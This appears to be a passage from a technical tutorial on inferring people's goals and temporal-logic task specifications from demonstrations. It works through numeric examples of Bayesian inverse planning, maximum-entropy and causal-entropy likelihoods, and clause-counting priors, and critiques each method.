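where λ (lambda) sets how strongly the observer favours short goals. The λ in front is the same for every goal and cancels. He lists all expressions up to some length, multiplies prior and likelihood for each, and divides by the total. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) does the same with its own list of goals and calls the result exact. It is exact only for the goals on the list.

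In an example with illustrative numbers, a woman walks to A, then to C, and stops. An observer compares three goals, "A then C", "A and C", and "(A or B) then C". He sets τ to 1 and λ to 0.5, and counts And as one rule, like Then. A and C are equally far from her starting point, so she needs 8 steps to visit both in either order. Going to B and then C would take 10 steps.

"A then C" has one intention, which matches what she did, so it produces the observed order with probability 1. "A and C" has two intentions with equal cost, so she would visit A first with probability 0.5. Under "(A or B) then C" she could also have gone through B, but that costs 2 more, so she goes through A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. This goal is two rules longer than the others, so its prior is lower than theirs by a factor of exp(−2 × 0.5), or 0.37.

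Given the intention "A, C", the path has the same probability under all three goals, so P(a | i) cancels. The other intentions contribute nothing, because each would have led her to finish somewhere else or to visit B.

| Goal | Rules | Relative prior | Probability of the observed order | Weight | After one day | After two identical days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 55% | 65% |
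| A and C | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 16% |
| (A or B) then C | 5 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 18% | 19% |

Each goal's weight is its relative prior times the probability of the observed order. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 1.82, gives the percentages for one day. These percentages cover only these three goals. If the observer adds "A then (B or C)", which also fits, all three percentages fall, but the ratios between them stay the same.

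If she does exactly the same on the next day, the observer multiplies by the likelihood again but not by the prior. The weight of "A and C" halves again to 0.25, while the weight of "(A or B) then C" falls by only 12%, to 0.29, and is now the larger of the two. "(A or B) then C" was behind on the first day because the prior penalizes its extra length. That penalty applies only once, whereas "A and C" loses half its weight every day because it allows either order and she always uses the same one. After ten identical days, "A then C" would stand at about 90%, "(A or B) then C" at 9% and "A and C" at 0.1%.

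A goal that allows more behaviours gives each one a smaller probability, so the observer can infer order from someone who always behaves the same way. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one that leaves this out, giving a path a likelihood of 1 if it fulfils the goal and 0 if it does not. Under the simpler model, "A then C" and "A and C" in the example would tie at 42% each, and they would still tie after a hundred identical days.

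The second day is new evidence only if she makes a new choice each morning. Suppose she wants A and C in any order, happened to start with A once, and has kept doing so out of habit. Then the second day was bound to look like the first, and the percentages should stay at 55, 27 and 18. People have habits, so an observer who sees a month of identical mornings and counts each one as new evidence will be much too sure that the order matters to her.

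The way the world works can also determine the order of a person's actions. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues mention a water gun, which works only if one pours in the water, pumps in air and then presses the trigger. An observer will rightly infer a goal with two Thens, but the person cares about squirting water, not about the sequence, and would skip the pumping if the gun didn't need it.

The same sum works for unfinished paths, but the observer has to know that they are unfinished. If the woman has stopped for good at C, "A then C then B" has probability 0. If the observer lost sight of her there, it is still possible. Each step between stops also adds evidence. If τ is 1, a step that takes her closer to C and further from B multiplies the odds of "A then C" against "A then B" by about 7, for the same reason that a step towards the coffee counted against the tea.

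### What makes a goal short

The length penalty comes from research on how people learn concepts such as "red or square". *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) gave each rule of a grammar a probability and calculated an expression's prior by multiplying the probabilities of the rules it uses. Longer expressions use more rules, so their prior falls roughly exponentially with length.

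Suppose there are three objects and three operators, giving six rules, each with probability 1/6. An expression with O rules then has prior (1/6)^O, which is the exponential formula with λ at about 1.8, since exp(−1.8) is about 1/6. "A then C" has a prior of 1/216, and "(A or B) then C" has a prior of 1/7776, which is 36 times lower. In the worked example, where λ was 0.5, the second prior was only 2.7 times lower than the first.

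With λ at 0.5, the size limit affects the answer. There are 27 expressions with three rules and 486 with five, so the number rises by a factor of 18 while the prior of each falls by a factor of only 2.7. If the observer stops at five rules, the five-rule expressions hold 84% of the prior. If he goes on to seven, he adds 10,935 expressions, which together hold more of the prior than all the shorter ones. Velez-Ginorio defends the size limit by arguing that much of the probability lies with the shorter goals. For three objects and three operators, the total stays finite without a limit only if λ is at least 1.8. At a lower λ, the observer should check whether his conclusion changes when he raises the limit by one step. The list may then become too long to go through, in which case he needs some way of searching it. The list is also too long in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), where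 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell up to 800 words.

Goodman's version also depends on the probability assigned to each rule. If the rule for adding an "or" has a lower probability than the rule for adding an "and", the prior gives alternatives a lower probability than conjunctions of the same length. Goodman and colleagues thought any particular setting would be arbitrary, so they averaged over all possible settings. As a result, their prior favours expressions that reuse a feature. In one of their examples, an expression that mentions the same feature twice is almost three times as probable as one of the same length that introduces a new feature. Act's formula counts rules and treats the two expressions alike. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues concede that different operators may deserve different priors.

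### The same goal in another spelling

The 2017 model treats And as a basic operator. In Act, And(A, C) is short for Or(Then(A, C), Then(C, A)). This form has the same intentions but takes seven rules (one Or, two Thens and four objects) instead of three, which lowers its prior by a factor of exp(4λ), or about 7.4 when λ is 0.5. In the example, the probability of "A and C" after one day is 5% instead of 27%, although the observer has seen her do the same things.

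The gap widens with each added And, because spelling out an And copies each of its parts. And(And(A, B), C) has 5 rules if And is basic and 19 if it is not, which makes its prior about 1,100 times smaller when And is not basic. The breakfast goal contains only one And, so it grows less, from 7 rules to 11.

Velez-Ginorio accepts that changing the syntax changes the priors and hence the judgments. The problem is older than Act. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, illustrate it with "red or square, but not both", which takes a long formula in ordinary logic but is as short as "red or square" in a language with a basic operator for "one or the other but not both". They mention Kolmogorov complexity as a partial remedy, since it measures length by the shortest program and depends on the programming language only up to an added constant. It helps little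 here, because a constant added to the length is a constant factor in the prior, which matters a good deal when the data are two mornings. Act also cannot define And once and reuse the definition, so the penalty grows with each use of And.

Piantadosi and colleagues studied which operators people think in. They taught people more than 100 concepts and looked for the set of basic operators that best explained which concepts were easy to learn. A rich set with redundant operators fitted better than a minimal one. This gives some support for counting And as a single rule, though the concepts were about sets of objects, not goals.

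An observer who lists expressions mechanically will also list some goals more than once. And(A, C) and And(C, A) express the same goal, but each gets its own prior. If he keeps both and adds their probabilities, "A and C" has twice the weight, and after one day's evidence it is as probable as "A then C", which can be written only one way at that length. He can avoid this by comparing lists of intentions and keeping the shortest expression for each list. Either way, he is making a decision about the prior and should report it.

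The table shows how much these choices change the example. Each cell gives the percentage after one day, then the percentage after two.

| Change to the example | A then C | A and C | (A or B) then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55, 65 | 27, 16 | 18, 19 |
| And spelled out through Or and Then | 72, 76 | 5, 3 | 23, 22 |
| Both spellings kept where a goal has two of equal length | 38, 48 | 38, 24 | 24, 28 |
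| λ raised to 1.8 | 66, 79 | 33, 20 | 2, 2 |
| Likelihood 1 for any path that fulfils the goal | 42, 42 | 42, 42 | 16, 16 |

"A then C" comes first or ties for first every time, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but the ranking of the other two goals is not. With λ at 1.8, for example, "(A or B) then C" would overtake "A and C" only on the seventh identical day. If she went to C first on just one morning, that would change the ranking more than any of these adjustments, because it would rule out both "A then C" and "(A or B) then C".

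### How the observer learns an alternative

Suppose A and B are equally far away, and on Monday the woman walks to A and stops. "A" uses one rule and gives this path probability 1. "A or B" uses three rules and gives it probability one half. With λ at 0.5, their weights are 1 and 0.37 × 0.5, so "A" has a probability of 84% and "A or B" has 16%. "A or B" is less probable because it is longer and because it allows a visit to B that did not happen.

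On Tuesday she walks to B. No intention of "A" ends at B, so the goal "A" has a likelihood of 0 and is ruled out in favor of "A or B". A looser goal, "A or B or C", also fits, but if C is as close as the others, it is one-sixth as probable as "A or B". The observer has therefore learned from two visits that B is an alternative to A, without concluding that she will take anything.

This reversal depends on two assumptions. One, which Velez-Ginorio states, is that she wanted the same thing on both days. If her goals can change overnight, "A on Monday and B on Tuesday" explains the visits at least as well, and a robot that brought her A on Wednesday might disappoint her. One of the models by Baker and colleagues had let goals change, but within a single walk. An observer would need more days to tell a stable "or" from changing goals, and even then couldn't tell them apart if she picked at random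 each morning.

The other assumption is that every visit counts. If she went to B by mistake on one day in a year, the likelihood of "A" would be zero, and no later visits could raise it. Goodman and colleagues allow for such mistakes in concept learning by letting any example be an outlier. Each outlier multiplies the likelihood by exp(−b), where the modeller sets b. Here, "A" could treat Tuesday as an outlier. With b at 4, the weight of "A" would be 0.018, against 0.092 for "A or B", so "A or B" would still be favoured by five to one. With b below about 2.4, "A" would stay ahead, and the observer would wait for a second visit to B before changing his mind.

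When one option is much closer, repeated visits to it are weak evidence that a person wants only that option. Velez-Ginorio describes drinking tea one morning because he is late and coffee takes longer to make, though he would be happy with either. If the goal is "A or B" and B is four steps further than A, the person visits A with probability 0.98. Ten visits to A therefore lower the probability that the goal is "A or B" only from 27% to 23%.

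The breakfast goal is harder to infer because it has an alternative and an unordered pair. On the first morning the observer sees tea and then a scone. "Tea then scone" has three rules and the full goal has seven, so the shorter goal is about nine times as probable. On the second morning he sees coffee, milk and a scone, which rules out "tea then scone". Two goals of seven rules now fit well: the real one, and "(tea or (coffee then milk)) then scone". With the walking costs given earlier, the fixed-order goal has 52% of their combined probability and the real one has 48%. The two are close because getting milk before coffee is the longest of the three routes, so the observer would rarely see it even if he had the right goal. Only a morning with milk first would settle the question in favour of the real goal, and at a probability of 0.04 per morning he might wait several weeks for one.

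### Which parts of a goal compose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional definition: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts fully determine the meaning of the whole. Whether Act is compositional in this sense depends on how one defines the meaning of a goal, and Velez-Ginorio tries two definitions.

Act passes if a goal's meaning is its list of intentions, because Act's rules build the list for any expression from the lists for its parts. No step requires a map.

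He argues that treating the meaning as a list of movements fails. His counterexample is a walk from the bottom left corner of a square room to the top left and then the top right. Two diagonal steps lead straight from the start to the top right, but taking them after "up, up" would send the walker into the wall.

This counterexample is narrower than he makes it sound. He writes that the movements do not compose in any way, but he shows only that they do not compose by joining the lists. Someone with a map of the room could follow each list from the starting corner to find the two objects, then work out the walk from one to the other. That counts as composition under the broad definition, which allows any function of the parts, but it leaves him without a rule that works without the map.

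One can also repair the case by having each object mean a route from wherever she is, rather than a fixed list of steps. "Then" means walking to the first object and starting the second route from there. The inference procedure already does this by solving one MDP per object and using the solutions in turn.

When a goal includes a choice, the option she picks can depend on what comes after it, which the square room does not show. Suppose A is 2 steps from the start and B is 3, while C is 5 steps from A and 2 from B. If she wants just "A or B", she goes to A with probability 0.73. If she wants "(A or B) then C", the route through A takes 7 steps and the route through B takes 5, so she goes to A with probability 0.12. An observer who worked out how she acts on "A or B" and then added a walk to C would get the wrong probabilities. He has to write out the complete intentions first, "A then C"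 and "B then C", and apply the softmax once, to their total step counts.

This lets him split the inference into two parts. He works out the intentions of every expression only once. For each new map, he solves one MDP per object, then adds up the distances along each intention. With three objects, this gives him all nine distances he needs: three from the start and six between objects, counting each direction separately. If the woman moves house, he only has to recompute the distances and can keep the goals he has inferred and their intentions, whereas a record of her movements in the old kitchen would not help him in the new one.

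## Inferring a specification by comparing demonstrations with random behaviour

In Act, the observer can calculate how probable a path is because each goal has a list of intentions and each intention has a walking cost. An LTL formula has neither and only sorts trajectories into successes and failures, so the observer needs another way to judge how well the formula explains what someone did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (NeurIPS 2018) compare how often the demonstrations satisfy a formula with how often random actions would. If a random walker would reach the tea on one morning in ten, and a woman reaches it every morning, she probably wants tea. If a random walker would also cross the kitchen mat nearly every morning, her crossing it is only weak evidence about what she wants.

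### An earlier method that counted violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already looked for LTL formulas that the demonstrations violate less than random behaviour does. A trajectory's violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. Under "the room is always clean", a robot that leaves the room dirty for two steps has a lower cost than one that never cleans. Each formula gets one score for how far the demonstrations' cost falls below that of random behaviour and another for its length. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters formulas, then searches for those that no other formula beats on both scores.

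In Kasenberg and Scheutz's first test, an agent's goal was to be in a good state all the time, but each attempt to get there succeeded only 1% of the time. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the agent tried at every step and succeeded once. When they scored formulas by the states the agent visited, 18 of 20 runs returned a formula that is always false, and two returned the right one. When they scored formulas by the actions the agent chose, all 20 runs found the right one.

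The method was slow, taking about nine hours in a test with a cleaning robot and 77 states. It never returned the exact formula behind the demonstrations, but it did return "the room is always clean", which is simpler and leads to the same behaviour. The scores are costs, not probabilities, so an observer cannot combine them with a prior.

### Turning success rates into a likelihood

Specifications are again sets of trajectories, here all of the same length, so "and" is the intersection of two sets and "or" is their union. The loosest specification, "true", contains every trajectory, and the strictest, "false", contains none.

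Let q be the probability that random actions satisfy a specification, and p the probability that the demonstrator does. Knowing p does not determine how she behaves, since she might succeed in the same way every time or in many different ways. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution that is as close to random behaviour as p allows. It follows in three steps:

1. Start with r(x), the probability that random actions produce the trajectory x.
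2. Multiply the probability of every success by one factor and that of every failure by another. The specification gives no reason to treat two successes differently.
3. Choose the factors so that the successes add up to p and the failures to 1 − p. Under random actions they add up to q and 1 − q, so the factors are p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q).

A successful trajectory therefore has probability r(x) × p/q, and a failed one has r(x) × (1 − p)/(1 − q). For n independent demonstrations, the observer multiplies these together. The r(x) terms are the same for every specification and cancel. If k of the demonstrations succeed, this leaves the weight

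(p/q)^k × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − k)

The observer does not know p, so he uses k/n, the success rate in the data. Taking the logarithm then gives the score:

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two success rates. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as the difference between them increases.

The divergence grows whether the demonstrator satisfies a specification more often or less often than random actions do, so it can't distinguish a specification from its negation. If a woman always reaches the tea and random actions reach it with probability 0.1, the two rates are 1 and 0.1 for "reach the tea", and 0 and 0.9 for "never reach the tea". Both pairs have the same divergence. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions.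 They give a prior probability of 0 to any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions do, and the same prior to all others.

### A case with two places

Suppose random actions reach A and B independently, each with probability 0.1, so they reach at least one with probability 0.19. An observer has five demonstrations. The table gives the weight of each specification, which is the exponential of its score, for two possible sets of demonstrations.

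| Specification | Random rate q | All five reach only A | Four reach only A, one only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | ruled out | ruled out |
| A | 0.1 | 100,000 | 910 |
| B | 0.1 | ruled out | 1.2 |
| A or B | 0.19 | 4,039 | 4,039 |
| Anything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all five demonstrations reach A, the weight of "A" is (1/0.1)^5 and that of "A or B" is (1/0.19)^5, so "A" has about 25 times the weight of "A or B". If one of the five reaches only B, "A" has a success rate of 0.8 and its weight falls to 8^4 × (0.2/0.9), or about 910. "A or B" then has about 4.4 times the weight of "A".

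Act gives similar results. With A and B equally far away, five visits to A favour "A" over "A or B" by 2^5, or 32 to 1, before the prior is applied. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) describes the score as a generalisation of the size principle from research on concept learning, which states that a hypothesis covering fewer cases gains more from each case it fits. Distance also matters in both methods. If random actions reached B only 1% of the time, "A or B" would have a random rate of 0.109, and the five visits to A would favour "A" by only 1.5 to 1.

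The methods differ in how they treat the route. Under the maximum-entropy likelihood, a path straight to A and one that wanders before reaching A are equally good evidence for "A", because the score counts only successes. It therefore ignores the information in individual steps that helped to tell tea from coffee in the kitchen example.

The estimate of p also matters when there are few demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte recommends estimating p when there are many demonstrations and setting it by hand when there are few. If the observer estimates p in the mixed data, she can explain the visit to B under "A" as one failure in five. If she instead assumes that the demonstrator succeeds 99% of the time whatever the task is, that failure becomes much less probable, and "A or B" is favoured by 36 to 1 instead of 4.4 to 1.

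### Why the strictest specification wins

If all the demonstrations satisfy a specification, p is 1 and the weight is (1/q)^n. A smaller q gives a higher weight, so among these specifications, the one that random actions satisfy least often has the highest weight.

This leads to a bad result if the hypothesis space is unrestricted. Suppose the five demonstrations that reach A are different paths of ten steps, with four possible deterministic moves at each step. Random actions produce each of these paths with probability 1/4^10, or about one in a million. The specification "one of these five paths" therefore has a random rate of about 1 in 210,000 and a weight of about 4 × 10^26, compared with 10^5 for "A". An observer who accepted it would conclude that she wanted to make precisely those moves, and it would give a robot no guidance from a different starting square.

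Anyone who learns only from successes faces this problem. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out that the simplest description of any set of positive examples accepts everything, while the strictest accepts only the examples. Building on earlier work, they set a maximum size for the description and look for a strictest one within that limit. They also cite Gold (1967), who proved that for some classes of models, including finite automata, no number of positive examples alone can guarantee exact identification.

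A prior that penalises length can serve the same purpose as a size limit. Spelling out all five paths move by move in a language like Act would take 99 rules, against one for "A". With λ at 0.5, the penalty is a factor of about 2 × 10^21, which leaves the list of paths ahead by only two to one. With λ at 1, "A" is far more probable. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a flat prior, so only their choice of candidates guards against such lists, and that choice determines much of what is inferred. A designer who leaves out "one of these five paths" has already decided that the demonstrator does not care about the exact path.

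Another option is to infer only prohibitions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ranks possible prohibitions on states, actions and features by likelihood. This hypothesis space is much smaller, but it contains no goals such as "coffee and then milk".

### Searching specifications in order of strictness

The preference for strict specifications also speeds up the search. Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is quick, but computing q can be slow because the observer has to count or sample the ways random actions could succeed. An efficient search therefore computes q as rarely as possible.

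If one specification implies another, every trajectory that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so the first's q is no higher than the second's. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the first scores at least as high, so the observer does not need to compute q for the second.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidates in a graph that runs from "false" at the bottom to "true" at the top, with arrows from stricter specifications to the looser ones they imply. The algorithm works upwards from "false", layer by layer. At each specification it counts the demonstrations that succeed. If an immediate predecessor has the same count, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes q and the score, and keeps the best specification so far.

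With two places, the order is "false", "A and B", then "A" and "B" side by side, then "A or B", then "true". Suppose four demonstrations reach only A and one reaches only B. The numbers of demonstrations that satisfy each specification are then 0, 0, 4, 1, 5 and 5. The algorithm skips "A and B" because its count is no higher than that of "false", and skips "true" because all five demonstrations already satisfy "A or B". It computes q only for "A", "B" and "A or B". If all five demonstrations reach only A, it computes q only for "A".

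Before the search, the researchers had to work out which candidate formulas imply which others, and they did this with a solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. The results depend only on the formulas, so they can reuse them on a different map. Roy and colleagues still consider this step a possible bottleneck for full LTL, which has many more formulas.

### Learning to dry off before recharging

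Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on the grid with charging tiles, lava, water and drying tiles. The robot already had the rules about charging and lava, and a human operator gave five demonstrations to teach it the rule about drying off.

The researchers generated the candidate formulas from a small grammar. Each formula meant that a condition on the tile colours was always true, or had been true at least once, and a condition could take the form "if this, then that". Removing formulas that could never be true left 930 candidates.

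The search computed q for 172 of the candidates, about 18%, and took roughly 95 seconds, excluding the time spent ordering the candidates. The formula it selected was exactly the rule the operator had in mind: "whenever the robot is on a charging tile and has been in water, it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile".

The result shows that five demonstrations can be enough to pick one rule involving memory out of 930 candidates. The experiment used one map, one set of demonstrations and one target rule, which was among the candidates, so it can't tell us how often the method would succeed. The robot also knew two of the three rules in advance.

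The result also depended on the choice of demonstrations. The grammar includes the formula "never step in water", which is stricter than the rule about drying off, since a robot that never gets wet never needs to dry. If the robot had stayed out of the water in all five demonstrations, the stricter formula would have scored higher. The operator therefore had to show the robot getting wet and drying off, which many people would not think to do if there was a dry route to the charger.

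### What the lava example supports

The same paper compares specifications with a learned Markov reward, the one that led the robot through lava after the researchers removed a charging tile. They had fitted this reward to features for lava, charging tiles and being wet, using a discount factor of 0.69. This is low enough that even a short detour greatly reduces the discounted reward.

For example, suppose recharging is worth 10 and entering lava carries a penalty of 2. In the original map, a safe route reaches a charger in three steps and is worth 10 × 0.69^3, or 3.3. Without that charger, the nearest safe route takes nine steps and is worth 0.35. A three-step route that enters lava on the second step is worth 3.3 − 2 × 0.69^2, or 2.3, so the robot takes it. Any penalty above about 6.2 would keep it out of the lava. But in the original map, the safe route is as short as the one through lava,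 so the robot's best path is the same whether the penalty is 2 or 7, and we can't tell from that path which penalty is right.

One example shows that a learned reward can fit the demonstrations and then fail after a small change to the map. It does not show how often this happens, or that learned specifications fail less often. The comparison is also uneven, because the reward-learning method had to infer the danger of lava from demonstrations, whereas the researchers gave the robot the rule against lava in the experiment with specifications. A fairer test would be to learn a reward and a specification from the same demonstrations and try them on many altered maps.

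A wrong specification can also fail on a new map. A robot that had learned "never step in water" would not reach the charger on any map where the only route crossed water. This is safer than walking into lava, but the robot would still run out of power. Specifications have a clearer advantage when rules are combined. A robot that satisfies the intersection of two specifications satisfies both, but when two rewards are added, a gain on one can make up for a violation of the other, depending on their relative scales.

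### When the demonstrator cannot foresee chance

The 2018 likelihood goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a woman wants to come home with milk. The far shop always has it, and the near shop has it half the time. Choosing a shop at random would succeed with probability 0.75, and she succeeds with probability 0.9. The formula multiplies the probability of each success by 0.9/0.75 and that of each failure by 0.1/0.25:

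| What happens | Random choice | 2018 likelihood | Only her choices change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far shop, milk | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Near shop, milk | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Near shop, no milk | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

According to the 2018 likelihood, she goes to the near shop on 40% of days and finds milk there 75% of the time, although the shop has it only 50% of the time. This would require her to choose the near shop more often on days when it has milk, but she cannot know in advance which days those are. The last column keeps the shop's chance of having milk fixed at 50%, so she can go there on only 20% of days if she is to succeed 90% of the time.

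Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, make this correction in general. Causal entropy measures how spread out someone's actions are, given only what has happened so far. They choose the policy with the most causal entropy among those with the right success rate, and calculate it backwards from the end:

- A finished trajectory has value θ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not.
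- Before a chance event, the value is the average of the possible next values, weighted by their probabilities.
- Before a decision, the value is ln(Σ exp(Q)), where Q is the value of each available action.
- The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).

The last rule is the softmax again, with θ in place of 1/τ. A higher θ means a higher success rate, so the observer can adjust θ until the rate is right. In the example, the far shop has value θ and the near shop θ/2, and a θ of about 2.8 gives the near shop its probability of 0.2. If the world is deterministic, there are no chance outcomes to foresee, so the two models agree.

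The change matters most for failed attempts. In the 2018 formula, a failure multiplies a specification's weight by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is less than 1 whenever the demonstrator is better than random, so failing at a task counts as evidence against that task however sensible the actions were. The causal model can count sensible actions in the task's favour even if bad luck spoils the result, much as Kasenberg and Scheutz did by scoring actions instead of states.

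Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested this with one demonstration in which wind kept an agent from completing the recharging task. They set the success rate to 0.9 for every specification. The causal model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of "avoid lava", "eventually recharge" or no task at all. The 2018 model ranked the true task last, below even the option of having no task.

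Another test used six demonstrations on a grid where the agent slipped to the left with probability 1/32. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off within the ten steps allowed. The observer did not know which demonstration had failed. The table shows the logarithm of each specification's likelihood relative to random actions, and the size of the diagram needed to calculate it.

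| Specification | Relative log-likelihood | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| Recharge and do not recharge while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three | 27 | 577 |

The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is 12 higher under the full task than under the runner-up, which makes them about 160,000 times as probable. But the researchers compared only eight hand-picked specifications, so they tested the likelihood but not a method of searching for specifications.

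### From exponential to polynomial time

The backward calculation seems to need a tree of every possible history, because a specification may depend on the whole history. With four moves and two outcomes for each (slip or no slip), the number of histories grows eightfold with every step, reaching 8^10, or about a billion, after ten steps.

A binary decision diagram shrinks the tree by removing any choice that makes no difference to success and merging any two branches that continue identically. For example, if the task is "avoid lava", no choice can affect success after the agent has touched lava, so everything that follows collapses into a single failure. Two histories also merge if they reach the same square at the same time with the same progress on the task, such as "wet and not yet recharged".

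Each time step has a limited number of combinations of square and progress, so lengthening the episode by one step adds at most a fixed number of nodes. The diagram's size therefore grows in proportion to the episode's length. Building the diagram and doing the calculation take polynomial time. In the experiment, the largest diagram had 1,913 nodes.

The diagram represents both moves and chance events as strings of yes-or-no choices, so a slip with probability 1/32 becomes five coin flips that all come up heads. Choices removed from the diagram do not affect success, but a removed decision still affects the value before it. If both options have value v, the value before the decision is ln(exp(v) + exp(v)), or v + ln 2, so the algorithm adds ln 2 for every yes-or-no decision it skips. A skipped coin flip needs no correction because the average of v and v is v.

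The program must build these diagrams from smaller ones, because creating the full tree first would take exponential time. Whether the time stays polynomial also depends on how much progress must be tracked for the specification, so ten errands in any order still take a lot of computation, even if long episodes no longer do.

The causal likelihood also seems to lack the property that made the earlier search fast. In the table, adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score from 5 to 4, although the only fault Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia report in any demonstration is the failure to dry off. The score probably drops because someone worried about slipping into lava would have kept further away from it. A stricter specification can therefore score lower even when the same demonstrations satisfy it, and a search that skips the looser one, as the 2018 algorithm does, could miss the better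 answer.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open which specifications to try, a problem that *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addresses. They also leave open how to set the prior. They consider a prior essential for avoiding specifications that fit the demonstrations too closely, but warn that it can outweigh the structure in the likelihood that a search relies on and make the search much harder.

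## Inferring required subtasks and the order between them

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) considered only formulas of one form, which made it easier to choose candidate specifications and a prior. Each formula lists conditions that must always hold, subtasks the demonstrator must complete, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a certain order. The observer can then infer a formula from a few successful demonstrations.

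### Three kinds of clause

One of their examples is setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces, around a centrepiece that nobody may touch. The formula joins its clauses with "and", so an acceptable performance satisfies all of them. The clauses take three forms:

- **Standing condition:** "always a". For example, the demonstrator's hands always stay clear of the centrepiece.
- **Required subtask:** "if c, then eventually a". If the meal includes soup, the bowl is eventually in its place. The condition c describes the situation at the start, which the demonstrator does not control.
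- **Precedence:** "if c, then (not b) until a". If the meal needs the large plate, the small plate stays off the table until the large one is there.

In the full setting, the bowl sits on the small plate and the small plate on the large one, so the large plate comes first and the bowl last. The method also counts precedences implied by others, such as the large plate before the bowl, so a chain of three pieces gives three precedence clauses. Adding one standing condition and eight required pieces brings the true formula to 12 clauses.

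When the candidate conditions and subtasks are given, the observer only has to infer which conditions matter, which subtasks are required, and which subtasks must come before others.

### Three priors over orderings

In the prior, each candidate condition or subtask enters the formula with probability 0.8, independently of the others. For the order, Shah and colleagues tried three random procedures:

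- **Single chain:** shuffle the subtasks and require exactly that order.
- **Sets of chains:** shuffle the subtasks, then go through them and start a new chain after each one with probability 0.3. Subtasks in the same chain must keep their order, but different chains can interleave freely.
- **Forest:** shuffle the subtasks and add them one at a time, either as the root of a new tree or below an existing root. A subtask must come before everything below it. A new tree has weight 5, and an existing tree has a weight equal to its size.

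With two subtasks, the single chain always orders them, and each order has probability 1/2. Sets of chains leave them unordered with probability 0.3. In the forest, the second subtask attaches to the first with weight 1 or starts a new tree with weight 5, so the two are unordered with probability 5/6.

All three procedures exclude part of the breakfast goal. In a forest, a subtask can have several successors but only one immediate predecessor, so the forest prior can express "coffee, then milk and a scone in either order", but not "coffee and milk in either order, then a scone". The second order can be written by combining two allowed clauses, "coffee before scone" and "milk before scone", but every prior gives that combination zero probability.

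A reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* suggested merging the three priors by choosing one at random for each sample. An observer who does not know what kind of order to expect could then infer it from the data, although the merged prior would still not include the breakfast order.

### Each clause doubles the odds

To score a formula exactly, the observer would need to know how often random behaviour satisfies it. Shah and colleagues instead estimate this frequency from the number of clauses. The n clauses of a formula can be true or false in 2^n combinations, only one of which makes them all true. If all combinations are equally likely, random behaviour satisfies the formula with probability 1/2^n, so each demonstration that satisfies it contributes a weight of 2^n.

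Suppose every demonstration satisfies both a formula with five clauses and one with three. Each demonstration then favors the longer formula by 2^5/2^3, or 4 to 1. After five demonstrations, the longer formula is favored by 4^5, or 1,024 to 1, before the prior is applied. A demonstration that violates a formula counts against it without ruling it out. Shah and colleagues intended the penalty to cancel the contribution of four demonstrations that satisfy the formula.

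*Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) points out that this likelihood matches that of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues if the demonstrator nearly always succeeds and each clause is a fair coin flip under random behaviour. The count needs no model of the environment, so it is quick to compute and easy to transfer.

The coin-flip assumption can be far off, however, because precedence clauses are not independent. Random behaviour puts three pieces in a given order one time in 6, but treating the three clauses as separate coin flips gives one in 8. For a chain of all eight pieces, which has 28 precedence clauses, the assumption gives one in 268 million instead of the correct one in 40,320. Each demonstration therefore counts about 6,700 times too strongly in favour of the chain.

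### An order that was only a coincidence

Suppose the fork and the spoon can be put down in either order, and the demonstrator picks an order at random each time. The chance that five demonstrations all show the same order is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16. The likelihood of the formula with the extra precedence is then 2^5 times that of the formula without it. With the prior for sets of chains, which gives each order 0.35 and no order 0.3, the observer ends up 97% sure of a constraint that does not exist, compared with 76% under the forest prior.

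Coincidences become more common as the number of subtasks grows. Five unordered subtasks form ten pairs, and an average of 0.6 pairs will appear in the same order in all five demonstrations. After ten demonstrations, the average falls to 0.02. More demonstrations make false precedences rarer, but the odds in favor of any that remain are even higher.

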